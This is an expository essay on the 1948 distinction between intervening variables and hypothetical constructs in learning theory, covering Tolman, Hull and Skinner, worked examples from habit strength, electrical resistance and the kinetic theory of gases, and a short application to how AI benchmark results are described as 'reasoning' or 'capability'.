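# Intervening variables, hypothetical constructs and surplus meaning, from learning theory to AI capability terms

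## Background: unobserved terms in psychology and in AI testing

Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs are two kinds of term that scientists use to talk about something they have not observed. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) proposed these names in the psychology of learning because their colleagues were confusing the two. An intervening variable only summarises relations among things people have observed. Someone who uses a hypothetical construct also claims that some unobserved thing exists or some unobserved process happens.

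Their clearest illustration comes from electricity. A wire's resistance is the number of volts needed to drive each ampere through it, and a person who knows that relation knows everything the term means. By contrast, a statement about electrons means more than any set of statements about meter readings. Physicists support it with observations, but it could be false even if all the readings stayed the same.

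Psychologists in the 1940s had trouble with words like "drive", "habit strength" and "libido", and people who test artificial intelligence (AI) now have the same trouble with "reasoning", "understanding" and "capability". In both fields, the evidence is mostly behaviour under known conditions, but people describe that behaviour with words for something unobserved behind it.

### Why behaviourists distrusted unobserved causes

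Behaviourists held that psychology should study behaviour in animals and people that an outside observer can measure, and should stop relying on introspection, people's reports about their own minds. Part of their complaint was practical. Edward Tolman, later a leading behaviourist, ran into the problem as a graduate student at Harvard, according to an autobiographical sketch reprinted in Ritchie's *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964). His professor gave short speeches declaring introspection the method of psychology, and the students collected introspections from their subjects. But as far as Tolman could remember, none of the students made much use of them in a final write-up. He was relieved when a course introduced him to John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, who wanted objective measurement instead.

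Besides changing the method, Watson denied that any psychological process starts at the centre of the nervous system, as Delmore (2025) describes his position in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*. He held that even a thought is a response to movements in the speech muscles, and he suspected that psychologists who looked for the important events in the brain were setting up a "mind" to replace the soul. Clark Hull, a learning theorist at Yale, had a related worry. In *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, Hull (1937) remarked that people had long explained why organisms persist against obstacles and strive for goals by crediting a special agent called "mind", without settling what it was or by what principles it worked. With a cause this unspecified, people can say that a rat's mind guided it if it finds the food or misled it if it gets lost, but they cannot predict which will happen.

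By the 1940s, distrust of unobserved terms had become almost a reflex. MacCorquodale and Meehl describe "tough-minded" psychologists who used "unobservable" and "hypothetical" as terms of abuse and apologised for their theoretical entities, while physicists talked about atoms and mesons without apology. They also saw the opposite mistake in people who argued that if physics may have neutrons, psychology may have a libido that gets dammed up and flows back into old channels, as though all hypothetical entities had to be accepted or rejected together.

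### Operational definitions

Psychologists who still wanted to talk about what happens inside the animal set themselves conditions. Tryon (1940), who made inferences about the rat's mind, required that the parts of such an account be consistent with one another and fit the data. That requirement is fairly weak, since many accounts can fit the same data. A stricter one came from the physicist P. W. Bridgman, whose *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) tied the meaning of a magnitude such as length to the operations used to determine its value. Ritchie calls the book the "methodological bible" of the generation of behaviourists after Watson. For these behaviourists, an operational definition specifies what an experimenter must do and then observe for a term to apply.

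In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) worked out a definition for the sentence "This rat expects food at location L". They began with the definition they thought earlier writing had taken for granted. It covers a rat that has gone without food for more than twelve hours, has been trained on path P, and is then put on path P. Such a rat expects food at L if and only if it runs down P. The definition does not determine whether a rat expects food under any other conditions.

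They then rejected this definition because it made an "expectation" only a tendency to repeat a trained response, and their rivals, the stimulus-response theorists, already had a name for that. In their second definition, a hungry rat that has been trained on path P stands on P again, but something now blocks the path. Other paths lead away from P, and one of them points straight at L. The rat expects food at L if it runs down that path.

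One can test whether any rat meets a definition even though, as Tolman and colleagues noted, one cannot ask whether the definition is true. They let rats learn a roundabout route from a circular table to a food box, then blocked the route and added a dozen six-foot paths fanning out from the table, ten degrees apart. Three of the 56 rats refused to choose a path. Of the other 53, 19 (36 per cent) took the path that led most directly to where the food had been. Each rat had run the old route five times from the starting point, so presumably nearly all of them would have met the first definition. About two thirds of those that chose a path failed the second, which required taking the direct one. Both definitions used the same word, so someone who had certified the rats by the first and expected them to meet the second would have been wrong about most of them.

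A lamp also stood just behind the food box in training, and it was still there in the test. Delmore argues that the rats only had to head for a visible cue, with no need to store or reconstruct the layout of the maze. Tolman and colleagues had anticipated a version of this objection. They replied that only five rats took the two neighbouring paths, where the light fell at nearly the same angle, so the rats were using the lamp as a landmark and weren't merely running towards light. The reply has some force, but it doesn't show that the rats had a mental map. The dispute doesn't affect the definition, under which a rat that takes the path pointing at L expects food at L, whatever went on inside it. People who still argue about the lamp want to know something about the rat that the definition leaves out.

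### Why put anything between conditions and behaviour?

Even behaviourists who distrusted inner terms would have found it awkward to drop them and list only which conditions go with which responses. Lambert (1956) shows why with an example in *A Logical Analysis of Tolman's Theory of Learning*. Several rats, put in front of food, eat it, and the theorist concludes that rats in front of food eat. Two weeks later, another rat does not eat the food in front of it. The theorist learns that the earlier rats were very hungry and this one wasn't, so he adds a term and now says that a rat in front of food eats if and only if it *demands* food.

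The repair is empty if eating is the only sign of demand, because the new law then means only that rats eat when they eat. The law gains content when the experimenter can determine the demand independently of whether the rat eats, say by the hours since its last meal, and when the same demand helps to predict other behavior, such as how fast the rat runs or which way it turns.

A second reason came from latent learning. UTEP's *Edward Tolman* describes experiments in which one group of rats wandered through a maze for days without any reward. When food appeared in the goal box, these rats mastered the maze almost at once, while rats that had received food all along had improved gradually. Discussing one such study, by Tolman and Honzik, Ormrod (2008) draws the usual conclusion that the unrewarded rats must have been learning as much as the rewarded ones over the first ten days, though their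 behaviour did not reflect it. A theorist who recorded only current performance would have judged the unrewarded rats to be poor learners.

Tolman set out his scheme for such terms in a 1938 address, "The Determiners of Behavior at a Choice Point". The choice point is the place in a maze where a rat must turn left or right. On one side of the scheme stand the independent variables, the conditions that the experimenter can vary. On the other side stands behaviour, which Tolman measured with a "behavior ratio", roughly how often the rats turn one way rather than the other. The complete relation between them is some complicated function, which he called *f*₁. Between the two sides he inserted six variables, each answering to one condition. For a rat that last ate a day ago, and following UTEP's account, they look like this:

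| Condition | Inserted variable | In the rat at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Time since feeding (the "maintenance schedule") | Demand | It is hungry |
| The kind of goal | Appetite | It is after food and not water |
| The stimuli in the maze | Differentiation | It can tell the relevant ones apart |
| The movements the maze requires | Motor skill | It can carry them out |
| Previous runs | Hypothesis | It expects food on the left, say |
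| The build of the maze | Bias | It has a pull towards one side |

The single function now becomes two steps, one from the conditions to the inserted variables and one from those variables to the turn. An experimenter can study demand by changing only the feeding schedule, then study the other inserted variables in the same way. Tolman split *f*₁ up because testing all the combinations of conditions would be a "humanly endless task". Six conditions with five settings each make 15,625 combinations, while varying them one at a time takes at most thirty tests.

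MacCorquodale and Meehl did not find this reason very convincing. They pointed out that nobody can test every value of even one continuous variable, and that someone still has to check by experiment that the inserted variables together produce the behaviour as the theorist supposes. Their objection seems right, and it matters for prediction because the thirty tests can replace the thousands only if the variables combine in the untried cases as they did in the tried ones, which inserting six names does not guarantee.

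Scholars still disagree about what Tolman thought "demand" was. Delmore reads him as using his terms purely as instruments, and quotes him in 1959 calling his constructions "merely an aid to thinking". Amundson (1983), in *E. C. Tolman and the Intervening Variable*, reads him as a realist whom both behaviourists and their opponents misread. In his autobiography, Tolman calls intervening variables "hypothesized states or processes" and doubts that the 1948 distinction picks out two separate kinds of concept. His contemporary Edwin Guthrie was content to let him speak of a rat's "expectation" provided it involved no language, but said he would not use the term himself.

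### What Hull and Skinner wanted

Hull (1935), in *The Conflicting Psychologies of Learning*, complained that psychologists disagreed widely about theory. Two years later he proposed a remedy, which was to build theories deductively, as in geometry, and test them by experiment. In his method, the theorist begins with explicit postulates and operational definitions, deduces theorems from them, and compares the theorems with observation. If the theorems conflict with observation, the theorist must revise the postulates "ruthlessly". If nobody can tell whether the theorems and observations agree, the system is scientifically meaningless.

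Hull accepted postulates about things nobody could observe directly. His model was Copernicus, whose account of the solar system implied that Venus would show phases like the moon's. Copernicus had no telescope and could not have known about the phases, so Galileo's later observation of them strongly supported the theory. Hull thought that predicting phenomena no one had yet investigated let theorists avoid the circular reasoning of choosing postulates to fit the facts and then treating the fit as evidence.

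In his later work he connected conditions such as hours without food to results such as running speed through a chain of intermediate terms, including drive and habit strength (roughly, how well practice and reward have established a response). According to *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition*, when a prediction failed, the remedy was to modify the relations among these terms, sometimes by adding another. This is risky because a theorist who can always add a term can accommodate almost any result, unless the new term leads to new predictions.

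B. F. Skinner wanted far fewer unobserved terms between the conditions and the behaviour. *Burrhus F. Skinner* describes a programme that starts from the raw data of behaviour, takes no mediating concepts from unrelated fields, does not rely on the physiology of the day, and ends in a set of empirical mathematical laws. Skinner did use words like "drive" and "emotion", and even called emotion a "state" of the organism. But on MacCorquodale and Meehl's reading, by the state he meant only the stimuli that bring it about and its effects on how strongly the animal responds, so he was making no claim about the nervous system that a later discovery could refute.

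### The confusion of 1948

Three prominent theorists used inner terms, and it was hard to tell what each was committed to. Hull wrote of "symbolic constructs, intervening variables, or hypothetical entities" as though these were roughly equivalent. In his 1938 address, Tolman had replaced his own intervening variables with one of Hull's diagrams, although the diagram contained movements and nerve impulses that Hull supposed occurred inside the animal. Skinner felt close to Tolman and far from Hull.

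*Mediated Generalization and Stimulus Equivalence* (Eilifsen and Arntzen, 2021) describes a 1935 experiment in which Walter Shipley paired a buzzer with a tap on the cheek, which makes people wink, and separately paired a flash of light with a shock to the finger, which makes them pull the finger away. Seven of ten students then pulled the finger away when they heard the buzzer, though Shipley had never paired it with the shock. He proposed that the shock had also been making them wink, unobserved, and that the wink had become a signal for withdrawing the finger. Another experimenter, Lumsdaine, later reported seeing such winks, although only an abstract of his study survives. A wink is a movement that an observer can look for, but if "demand" is just a name for the part of a function that depends on feeding, there is nothing comparable to look for. Yet both come between stimulus and response,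 and a psychologist of the time could have called either an intervening variable.

### The same ambiguity in AI testing

In AI testing, a *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results, such as two hundred mathematics problems with a point for each correct final answer. A *score* is the resulting number, so a model that solves 150 of the problems scores 75 per cent. An *evaluation* is the whole procedure that produces the score, including the wording of the prompts, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts it gets. Changing any of these can change the same model's score on the same benchmark.

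A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that a statistician estimates from scores. If AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, the statistician may give each model a single number that accounts for most of the pattern. The calculation works equally well whether or not anything inside the models corresponds to that number.

After such a test, someone might write that "the model scores well because it reasons well." The writer may mean by "reasons well" only that the model gets high marks on tasks of this sort. In that case "because" explains very little, though the phrase may still be useful, as resistance is, if it places one result within a pattern that holds across many tests. Or the writer may mean that the model reached its answers by a certain kind of process, working from the problem through intermediate steps that its answer depends on. That could be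 false even if the scores were the same, since the model might have seen the answers during training.

A writer can also begin with the modest meaning of a term and end with the ambitious one. MacCorquodale and Meehl found this in psychoanalytic writing about libido. Psychoanalysts introduced the word as a general term for basic strivings, but a few pages later they described libido as flowing, being dammed up and turning into anxiety, without announcing or defending the change in meaning.

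There are therefore two separate questions about any capability term. The first is whether it summarizes results or makes a claim about something in the model. The second is what anyone may predict from it about tasks on which nobody has tested the system. Answering one does not answer the other. An engineer can use a wire's resistance to predict the current at an untried voltage without any view about electrons. A tester could be right that a model reasons its way through school algebra and still not know how it will do on a legal contract.

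## Intervening variables: terms that only summarise observed relations

MacCorquodale and Meehl wanted psychologists to keep the phrase "intervening variable" for terms that work as resistance does for the engineer with no view about electrons. They put this forward as a suggestion about usage, and would have accepted other labels if the looser use had already stuck. The conditions themselves are strict, though. A term is an intervening variable only if it meets all of these:

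1. The full statement of the term contains no words that one cannot reduce to the empirical laws, the general relations among observed quantities.
2. The truth of those laws is both necessary and sufficient for the truth of statements about the term.
3. One can obtain the term's quantity by suitably grouping terms in the equations for the laws, with no further inference.

They were less sure of the condition about grouping than of the others, but they couldn't think of an exception to it.

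They make an exception for words like "state". A theorist may call hunger a "state" of the rat, because the word indicates only that the conditions are internal. They would not allow "a state of the rat's hypothalamus", because it specifies where those conditions are.

The condition about truth concerns general laws, not particular observations. Suppose an experimenter times forty rats and concludes that rats run faster the longer they have gone without food, up to two days. That law also covers rats nobody has timed. MacCorquodale and Meehl knew that no finite set of observations is equivalent to such a law, but they thought this was a problem for philosophers of science and assumed throughout that induction is trustworthy. So someone who uses a pure intervening variable goes beyond the observed cases, but only as far as the law does, and the only risk they take is that the law is wrong.

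### Hull's equation for habit strength

The main worked case comes from Hull's *Principles of Behavior* (1943). Habit strength, which Hull wrote sHr, measures how firmly training has tied a response, such as pressing a lever, to a signal, such as a light. His Postulate 4 makes it depend on four conditions that an experimenter can set:

sHr = M(1 − e^(−kw)) · e^(−jt) · e^(−ut′) · (1 − e^(−iN))

| Factor | Condition | What happens as the condition increases |
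|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−kw) | w, the amount of reward each time | The factor rises from 0 towards 1 |
| e^(−jt) | t, the delay before the reward | It falls from 1 towards 0 |
| e^(−ut′) | t′, the time by which signal and response are out of step | It falls from 1 towards 0 |
| 1 − e^(−iN) | N, the number of rewarded trials | It rises from 0 towards 1 |

M is the greatest habit strength that any training could produce. The constants k, j, u and i set how steeply each factor rises or falls, and e is Euler's number, about 2.718.

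Invented values show how the equation works. Suppose M is 100, i is 0.05, and the reward is fairly large, prompt and well timed, so that the first three factors bring the ceiling down to 80. Habit strength is then 80 × (1 − e^(−0.05N)). After 10 rewarded trials the bracketed term is about 0.393 and habit strength is about 31.5. After 30 trials they are about 0.777 and 62.1. Another 30 trials raise habit strength only to about 76, because each trial closes about a twentieth of the remaining gap to 80.

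Habit strength cannot be observed directly, so the equation must be linked to behaviour. Hull assumed that if hunger and everything else stay constant, some measure of the response is proportional to habit strength. If each unit is worth 0.2 lever presses a minute, the rat should press about 6.3 times a minute after 10 trials and, with 62.1 units of habit strength, 12.4 times after 30. One could drop habit strength and write a single long function from the amount, delay, timing and number of rewards to the rate of pressing.

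### Does "cumulative reinforcement" exist?

Hull named the whole product but not its parts. MacCorquodale and Meehl point out that he could have named the last bracket, 1 − e^(−iN), and suggest "cumulative reinforcement". In the invented example, its value is 0.393 after 10 trials and 0.777 after 30. They then imagine a critic who asks whether cumulative reinforcement really exists.

MacCorquodale and Meehl answer that the critic can only be asking whether the equation is right. Nobody has claimed anything about cumulative reinforcement except that it is this function of N and multiplies the other factors to give habit strength. If the rats' behaviour depends on the four conditions as the equation specifies, then cumulative reinforcement "exists" in what they call a trivial sense.

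Even in this trivial sense, there could turn out to be no such thing as cumulative reinforcement. Suppose a second group of rats gets its rewards late, so that its ceiling is 40 instead of 80. By the equation, it should press about 3.1 times a minute after 10 trials and 6.2 times after 30. Both rates are half those of the prompt group, because the delay lowers the ceiling and leaves the last bracket unchanged. If the late group instead pressed 1.5 times a minute after 10 trials and 6.2 times after 30, it would have reached only a quarter of its 30-trial rate by the tenth trial, where the prompt group had reached half. The course of learning would then depend on the delay as well as on N, and no factor depending on N alone could be separated out. Someone might report this by saying that cumulative reinforcement does not exist. They would mean that the equation was wrong, and they would have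 learned this from the pressing rates, without examining the rats' internal workings.

This is why MacCorquodale and Meehl say it would be "meaningless" to accept Hull's findings and reject habit strength. We can be exactly as confident in the term as we are in the laws it summarises. But Hull's laws were partly a guess. He had worked from experiments that varied one condition and held the others constant. He assumed that the four separate curves would combine by multiplication, and proposed to check this in a "grand investigation" that MacCorquodale and Meehl still describe as yet to happen. If a longer delay alone halves the rate of pressing, and bad timing alone also halves it, then under the equation a rat that suffers both should press at a quarter of the original rate. Real rats might press at a third of it. Until someone had run the combined experiment, habit strength was an intervening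 variable for a law that nobody had fully established.

### Fifteen ways to group four factors

Hull could also have chosen different quantities to name. Multiplying the brackets together in other combinations, and naming each combination, gives the same predictions. MacCorquodale and Meehl count 15 "alternative and equivalent" sets of intervening variables in the one equation. They do not show the count, but presumably it is the number of ways to divide four factors into groups. A theorist can keep all four separate (1 way), join two and leave the others single (6 ways), make two pairs (3 ways), join three and leave one single (4 ways), or multiply all four together as Hull did (1 way).

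In their own illustration, a theorist joins the factors for amount, delay and number, and for some reason moves the timing factor into the denominator:

R = F(w, t, N) / e^(ut′)

Here R is the measured response and F is the product of the other three factors. The theorist might call e^(ut′) "lag" and F "net training". No experiment on rats could show that one of Hull and this theorist was right and the other wrong, as long as both defined their terms only by the equation.

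One can also describe the data without naming an intervening variable. Hull drew on experiments by Perin and Williams in which the response (n) varied with the number of rewards (N) and with hunger (h). MacCorquodale and Meehl remark that one can fit an equation, n = F(N, h), directly to those data without using habit strength.

MacCorquodale and Meehl treat habit strength and e^(ut′) alike. They find it plausible, but wrong, to object that habit strength refers to a lasting condition that training produces in the rat, whereas e^(ut′) is just an odd piece of arithmetic. Establishing habit strength as a condition of the rat would require a claim about the rat beyond the definition of a product. A theorist could add such a claim for e^(ut′) too, for instance that a signal leaves a trace circulating in the nerve cells and that the trace fades while the rat delays. The equation supports neither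 claim.

However, the 15 sets are equivalent only for conditions that the equation covers, and people want to use such terms elsewhere. Suppose an experimenter gives a new drug to the rats that had 30 prompt rewards, and their pressing falls from 12.4 to 6.2 a minute. A theorist who thinks in terms of a ceiling may suppose that the drug has halved it, and will expect thirty more trials to bring the rats to about 7.6 presses a minute. Another, who thinks in terms of cumulative reinforcement, may suppose that the drug has halved that. This would put the rats back where they were after about ten trials, and thirty more should bring them to about 13.8. The choice between these groupings was a matter of taste before the drug, but now the theorists expect different results. Hull's equation doesn't cover drugs, so it supports neither prediction. Each theorist has assumed that a new influence will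 act on the quantity they named. That assumption may be worth testing, but it isn't part of the intervening variable.

### What resistance summarises

Electrical resistance looks like a clearer example of an intervening variable than any in the psychology of learning. If 12 volts drive 2 amperes through a wire, its resistance is 6 ohms, and an engineer who wants 4 amperes will apply 24 volts. MacCorquodale and Meehl class resistance with what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called dispositional concepts, such as solubility and inflammability. To call sugar soluble is to say that it will dissolve if put in water.

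Carnap defined such terms conditionally: if someone applies a voltage, then the wire has a resistance of 6 ohms if and only if there are 6 volts for every ampere. Tolman and colleagues defined a rat's expectation in the same way. These definitions don't determine whether a rat has the expectation outside the stated conditions, or what resistance a wire in a drawer has. Everybody still says the wire has a resistance, and they are justified because wires of that kind have behaved regularly whenever anyone connected them.

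There are at least two reasons to doubt that the relation between volts and amperes is all people mean by resistance, and neither involves electrons.

Describing resistance with a single number already depends on a law. Dividing volts by amperes gives a figure for any piece of apparatus at any one voltage, but the figure is useful at other voltages only if it stays the same. For a copper wire at a steady temperature, it very nearly does. A lamp filament resists much more when hot, so an engineer who measured it cold would expect far too large a current at full brightness. "The resistance of this filament is 6 ohms" is therefore either a record of one measurement or a claim, which can be false, that the ratio is stable.

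Resistance also appears in other laws. A wire gives off heat at a rate equal to the square of the current times the resistance, so the 6-ohm wire gives off 24 joules a second at 2 amperes and 96 at 4 amperes. Doubling the wire's length doubles its resistance. Someone who had learned only the definition by volts and amperes would not know how resistance relates to heat or length.

MacCorquodale and Meehl make nearly this point about electric current, which can be measured by the silver it deposits, the deflection of a needle, or the hydrogen it separates out of water. These methods agree, but their agreement is an empirical fact that no definition guarantees. MacCorquodale and Meehl conclude that even the definition of an intervening variable need not be wholly conventional. On this view, resistance summarises a group of relations that might not have agreed with one another, and "so-and-so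 volts will give so-and-so amperes" is only the best known of them. Hull likewise depended on his measures agreeing when he tied one variable to several measures of a response.

Resistance still counts as an intervening variable, since volts, amperes, heat and length can all be measured, but it is harder to maintain that a person can know everything the term means. When physicists find another law involving resistance, they say that they have learned more about resistance, not that they have changed the word's meaning. In speaking this way, they treat resistance as a property of the wire that may have consequences nobody has yet listed, which seems to make the term a little more than shorthand for the relations already stated. One can keep the strict definition by adding each new law to it, but then the earlier definition gave no one a reason to look for the new law.

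### Convenience as the only test

MacCorquodale and Meehl conclude that if a statement about an intervening variable cannot be false while the laws are true, the only question one can raise about the term is whether it is convenient. They think many such terms are. It is easier to say "drive" than "the part of the equation for response strength that contains hours since the last full meal". They accept Tolman's "demand", Hull's habit strength and Skinner's "reserve", the number of responses an animal would still make if training stopped, on the same grounds.

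If an intervening variable only has to be convenient, any name for it should do. Lambert observes that Tolman used the word "demand" in his theory and not "Oink", and that the choice wasn't arbitrary. If "demand" were strictly an intervening variable, "Oink" would work just as well once Tolman had defined it by the same function of feeding times, just as an engineer could call resistance anything. A psychologist who feels that the swap would lose something is presumably attached to what "demand" suggests about wanting things, which the definition leaves out. Substituting a nonsense word is therefore a fair way to find out how a writer is using a term.

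Lambert himself draws a different lesson, that part of the meaning of any such term lies in its power to put facts in order, and that this part cannot be reduced to observations. In his example, the theorist needs the term "demand" to state one generalisation that covers both the rats that ate and the rat that refused. Lambert compares the term to the sign for "if … then" in logic, which also stands for nothing that anyone observes. He is right that observations have to be put in order, but MacCorquodale and Meehl never claimed otherwise. They reduce the term to general laws, and the law that connects hours without food to eating already orders the observations. His example does show that a theorist may not find the law at all without first having a term to try out in it, and calling the term a "convenience" understates this role.

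### Tolman's second thoughts

In 1949, a year after MacCorquodale and Meehl had held up his definition as exemplary, Tolman criticised purely operational intervening variables in a short discussion piece in the *Journal of Personality*. He now thought that a variable defined only by its ties to conditions and responses was no help unless the theorist also embedded it in a model.

His own record gave him some reason to think so. According to Smith (1983), in *Behaviorism and Logical Positivism*, Tolman adopted the language of measurement and functional equations in the mid-1930s, after a sabbatical in Vienna. While there, he probably attended meetings of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who wanted to tie scientific statements closely to observation. But he got little further than choosing what to measure, the proportion of left turns at the choice point, and he freely admitted that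 his system was a programme for a future theory. Under the 1948 conditions, an intervening variable is a quantity obtained by a *specified* calculation from observed values. Hull had written such calculations down, but Tolman had mostly just stated that they must exist. A "demand" that is an unknown function of feeding time summarises no known relation.

Krech and Klein (1952), in *Theoretical Models and Personality Theory*, complain that many of psychology's intervening variables only restate a finding in slightly more general terms. They imagine an experiment in which people are slow to recognise briefly flashed pictures that stir up sexual conflict. A psychologist explains that "inhibition" delayed the recognition but, when asked what inhibition is, describes it as a failure of recognition.

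People see dim light better the longer they have been in a dark room. A scientist could call this "dark adaptation", define it by minutes in the dark, and have a good intervening variable. Another scientist might suppose that a pigment in the eye, visual purple, recovers in the dark, and predict that the pigment in a test tube will recover at the same rate as people's sight improves. This adds a new measurement that doesn't require anyone to look at dim lights. Krech and Klein use the term "surplus value" for a theory's power to point to correlations that nobody has yet observed.

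The comparison is slightly unfair to summary terms. "Inhibition" fails because it summarises only one finding. Resistance does better, also without positing anything hidden: an engineer who has measured the volts and amperes for a wire can predict its heat. But the engineer needs the heating law, which had to be found by experiment, while the scientist who posited the pigment had a reason to expect the result before anyone had looked. This seems to be the help that Tolman found lacking in variables with a merely operational meaning.

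Scholars disagree over whether Tolman's remark showed a change of mind. It need not have, if Amundson is right that Tolman was a realist, someone who takes the terms of a successful theory to refer to real things. Amundson notes that the usual reading makes Tolman an exception, since other psychologists with cognitive theories tended to be realists, while stimulus-response theorists tended to define their terms by operations. This apparent exception is a reason to reread Tolman's writings, but by itself it isn't much evidence of what he believed.

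Tolman's writings support both realist and non-realist readings of his variables. In his 1932 book, as Smith quotes it, he compared them to the electrons and waves of physics. That sounds realist, and it also makes them sound like hypothetical constructs, since MacCorquodale and Meehl used the electron as an example of one. Smith finds that in the same book Tolman wavered over whether terms such as "purpose" only described behaviour or named something underneath that explained it. In a 1935 paper, Tolman argued that neither physics nor psychology reveals another reality behind immediate experience. Both sciences, he argued, construct rules for finding one's way from one experience to the next, and he wanted to distinguish instead between "reality and its maps". By the standards of that paper, comparing demand to the electron treats both as parts of the map.

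Tolman's 1949 remark fits an instrumentalist, who judges a theory by its use, about as well as it fits a realist. He complained that bare operational variables are no *help*, and someone can want a helpful model without believing in it. Ten years later he called his constructions an aid to thinking. His 1938 address, however, presents them only as a way to divide up one function, and MacCorquodale and Meehl had good grounds for reading that as only a summary. If Amundson is right, the pure intervening variable is more MacCorquodale and Meehl's invention than Tolman's, but that would not weaken the three conditions.

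### Skinner, Marx and Kendler

Other psychologists thought a science of behaviour should have only summary terms. Skinner held this view before MacCorquodale and Meehl supplied terms for it. *Some Notes on Theoretical Constructs* (Wilson, 2001) quotes him from 1931 on the flexion reflex, in which an animal draws back a limb when something hurts it. Skinner accepted a name for the correlation between the stimuli and the responses, but he called it gratuitous to assume further that a flexion reflex exists independently of the observations and that they approximate it.

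Skinner also disliked the idea that these variables stand between stimulus and response. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues*, he recalls that he used the name "third variables" for conditions, other than the stimulus, on which the strength of a reflex depends, and that Tolman called them "intervening". He suggests that this may have been where his kind of research parted from what became cognitive psychology. The difference in names matters because a variable such as hours without food is a condition outside the rat, set by the experimenter's feeding schedule, and doesn't need to intervene anywhere. If people call it "intervening", they are likely to ask where it intervenes and to look for the answer inside the animal.

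Skinner's complaint against theories about such in-between steps was practical. People hope a theory will lead them to look for conditions that affect behaviour, but in a passage in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record* (1999), he maintains that it frequently has the opposite effect. A teacher who explains that a pupil stopped working for lack of drive may feel that the matter is closed and never ask what happened to the pupil's timetable. The teacher can make this mistake whether "drive" is a hypothetical construct or a term that only summarises observed relations. A theory about an in-between step can also lead straight to an experiment, as it did for the scientist with the test tube.

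One advantage of Skinner's position is that it is safe from refutation by physiology. Wilson gives the example of conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal such as a tone comes before food. How well the conditioning works depends on the interval between the tone and the food. Wilson argues that if experiments have established that relation precisely, no physiological finding can overturn it. MacCorquodale and Meehl make much the same point about Skinner's whole system. If a discovery about the nervous system seems to conflict with his laws, he can reply that the physiologists must have missed something. Theorists who use hypothetical constructs cannot make this reply.

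Melvin Marx and Howard Kendler, both working in the tradition of Hull and Tolman, argued for summary terms. In *Intervening Variable or Hypothetical Construct?* (1951), Marx treated the difference between the two as one of degree and urged psychologists to replace hypothetical constructs with intervening variables as their experiments allowed. In *What Is Learned?* (1952), Kendler criticised the long dispute over whether a rat in a maze learns responses or expectations. He took intervening variables to be shorthand for the effects of conditions on behaviour, with no further meaning, and so regarded the dispute as a blind alley.

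Tolman and colleagues partly conceded this in 1946, when they wrote that under their first definition of expectation the difference between the two schools is "purely terminological". Their second definition, about the blocked path, still mentions only conditions and behaviour. But someone who ascribes an expectation in this sense makes a prediction about the blocked maze that someone who ascribes only a habit of repeating the trained run has no reason to make. Kendler's verdict therefore seems too sweeping. Where two summary terms cover different relations, it makes sense to ask which relation holds, and an experimenter can find out from the rat's behaviour alone.

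Wilson takes the argument against expectations further with a dilemma. An observer can infer what a rat expects only from its history and its response. If the response follows reliably from the history, the expectation adds nothing to the explanation. If it doesn't, the observer has no other way to tell what the rat expected. This argument works well against a theorist who invents an expectation after the event, but less well where nobody yet knows how the response depends on the history, as was the case before anyone had blocked the rats' path. At that stage, a supposition about what the rats expected gave the experimenters a particular arm of the maze to watch. Once the results are in, one can perhaps drop the supposition and keep the relation, which Wilson would say is the right thing to do.

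Skinner had trouble following his own rule. Elsewhere in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, he defines operationism as talk about one's observations, the procedures for making them, the logical and mathematical steps between statements, and "nothing else". *On the "Strength" of Behavior* (Simon, Bernardy and Cowie, 2020) describes what happened to his term "response strength". He first tried to equate it with the number of responses an animal makes after the rewards stop. Defined this way, response strength is a clear example of an intervening variable, which anyone can determine by counting. But the count proved unreliable, and Skinner kept using the term without saying what else it meant.

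Simon and colleagues question what "response strength" could now mean. If a shout is strong behaviour and a whisper weak, it is unclear whether whispering to a neighbour all through a lecture is stronger or weaker than shouting out one answer in four years at university. A psychologist who means how often a person does something can say "rate". Simon and colleagues see no advantage in calling this "response strength" instead, so the term is not even a convenient description. They add that people often go on to use it as an explanation, saying that the animal responds more because the response has grown stronger.

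## Hypothetical constructs: terms that assert something unobserved

The explanation that an animal responds more "because the response has grown stronger" is correct only if something in the animal has grown. Someone who gives this explanation could count every response correctly and still be wrong about the animal. MacCorquodale and Meehl reserve the name "hypothetical construct" for terms that carry this risk.

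MacCorquodale and Meehl's fullest example is the gas law. At a fixed temperature, a gas's pressure times its volume stays constant (PV = K), so halving the volume doubles the pressure. Anyone with a pressure gauge and a ruler can check this. The kinetic theory of gases explains the law by supposing that a gas consists of small moving particles. MacCorquodale and Meehl only outline how physicists derive the law from this assumption, but the derivation is short.

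### From moving particles to PV = K

Suppose the particles obey the ordinary laws of mechanics, are tiny compared with the distances between them, lose no energy when they bounce, and do not attract one another. A cubic box with sides of length L contains N of them, each with mass m.

1. One particle heads for a wall at speed u. It bounces straight back at the same speed, so its momentum changes from mu to −mu, and the wall receives the difference, 2mu.
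2. Before it can hit that wall again, the particle must cross the box and return, a distance of 2L. It therefore hits the wall u/2L times a second.
3. Each second it gives the wall a momentum of 2mu × u/2L, which is mu²/L. Momentum per second is force.
4. Pressure is force divided by area, and the wall's area is L². The particle's share of the pressure is mu²/L³, or mu²/V, because L³ is the volume of the box.
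5. All N particles together produce a pressure of N·m/V times the average of u².
6. Real particles move in all directions, and u is only the part of the motion towards one pair of walls. The square of a particle's full speed is the sum of the squares along three directions. No direction is special, so the average of u² is a third of the mean square speed, v².

This gives

PV = N·m·v²/3

To reach the gas law, the theorist needs one more supposition, that the particles' average energy of motion, mv²/2, does not change while the temperature stays the same. Everything on the right is then constant, and one can call it K. (MacCorquodale and Meehl write that the root mean square of the velocities is proportional to the temperature. In fact the mean square is, if one counts temperature from absolute zero, so doubling the temperature raises the typical speed by only about 41 per cent.)

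### Why nobody can run the derivation backwards

Suppose someone knows only that PV = K, where K is about 101 joules for a litre of gas at atmospheric pressure. To get back to the particles, they would have to split K into a number of particles, a mass, a squared speed and a factor of one third, but the pressures and volumes don't justify this split. MacCorquodale and Meehl call such splits "arbitrary breakups". Half as many particles, each twice as heavy, would give the same K, and so would a continuous fluid that obeyed the law.

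In the *Principia*, Isaac Newton showed that PV = K also follows if gas particles stay in place and repel their neighbours with a force that halves when the distance doubles. He left open whether air really works this way, and it doesn't. A physicist with only the gas law could not have chosen between Newton's stationary particles and moving ones.

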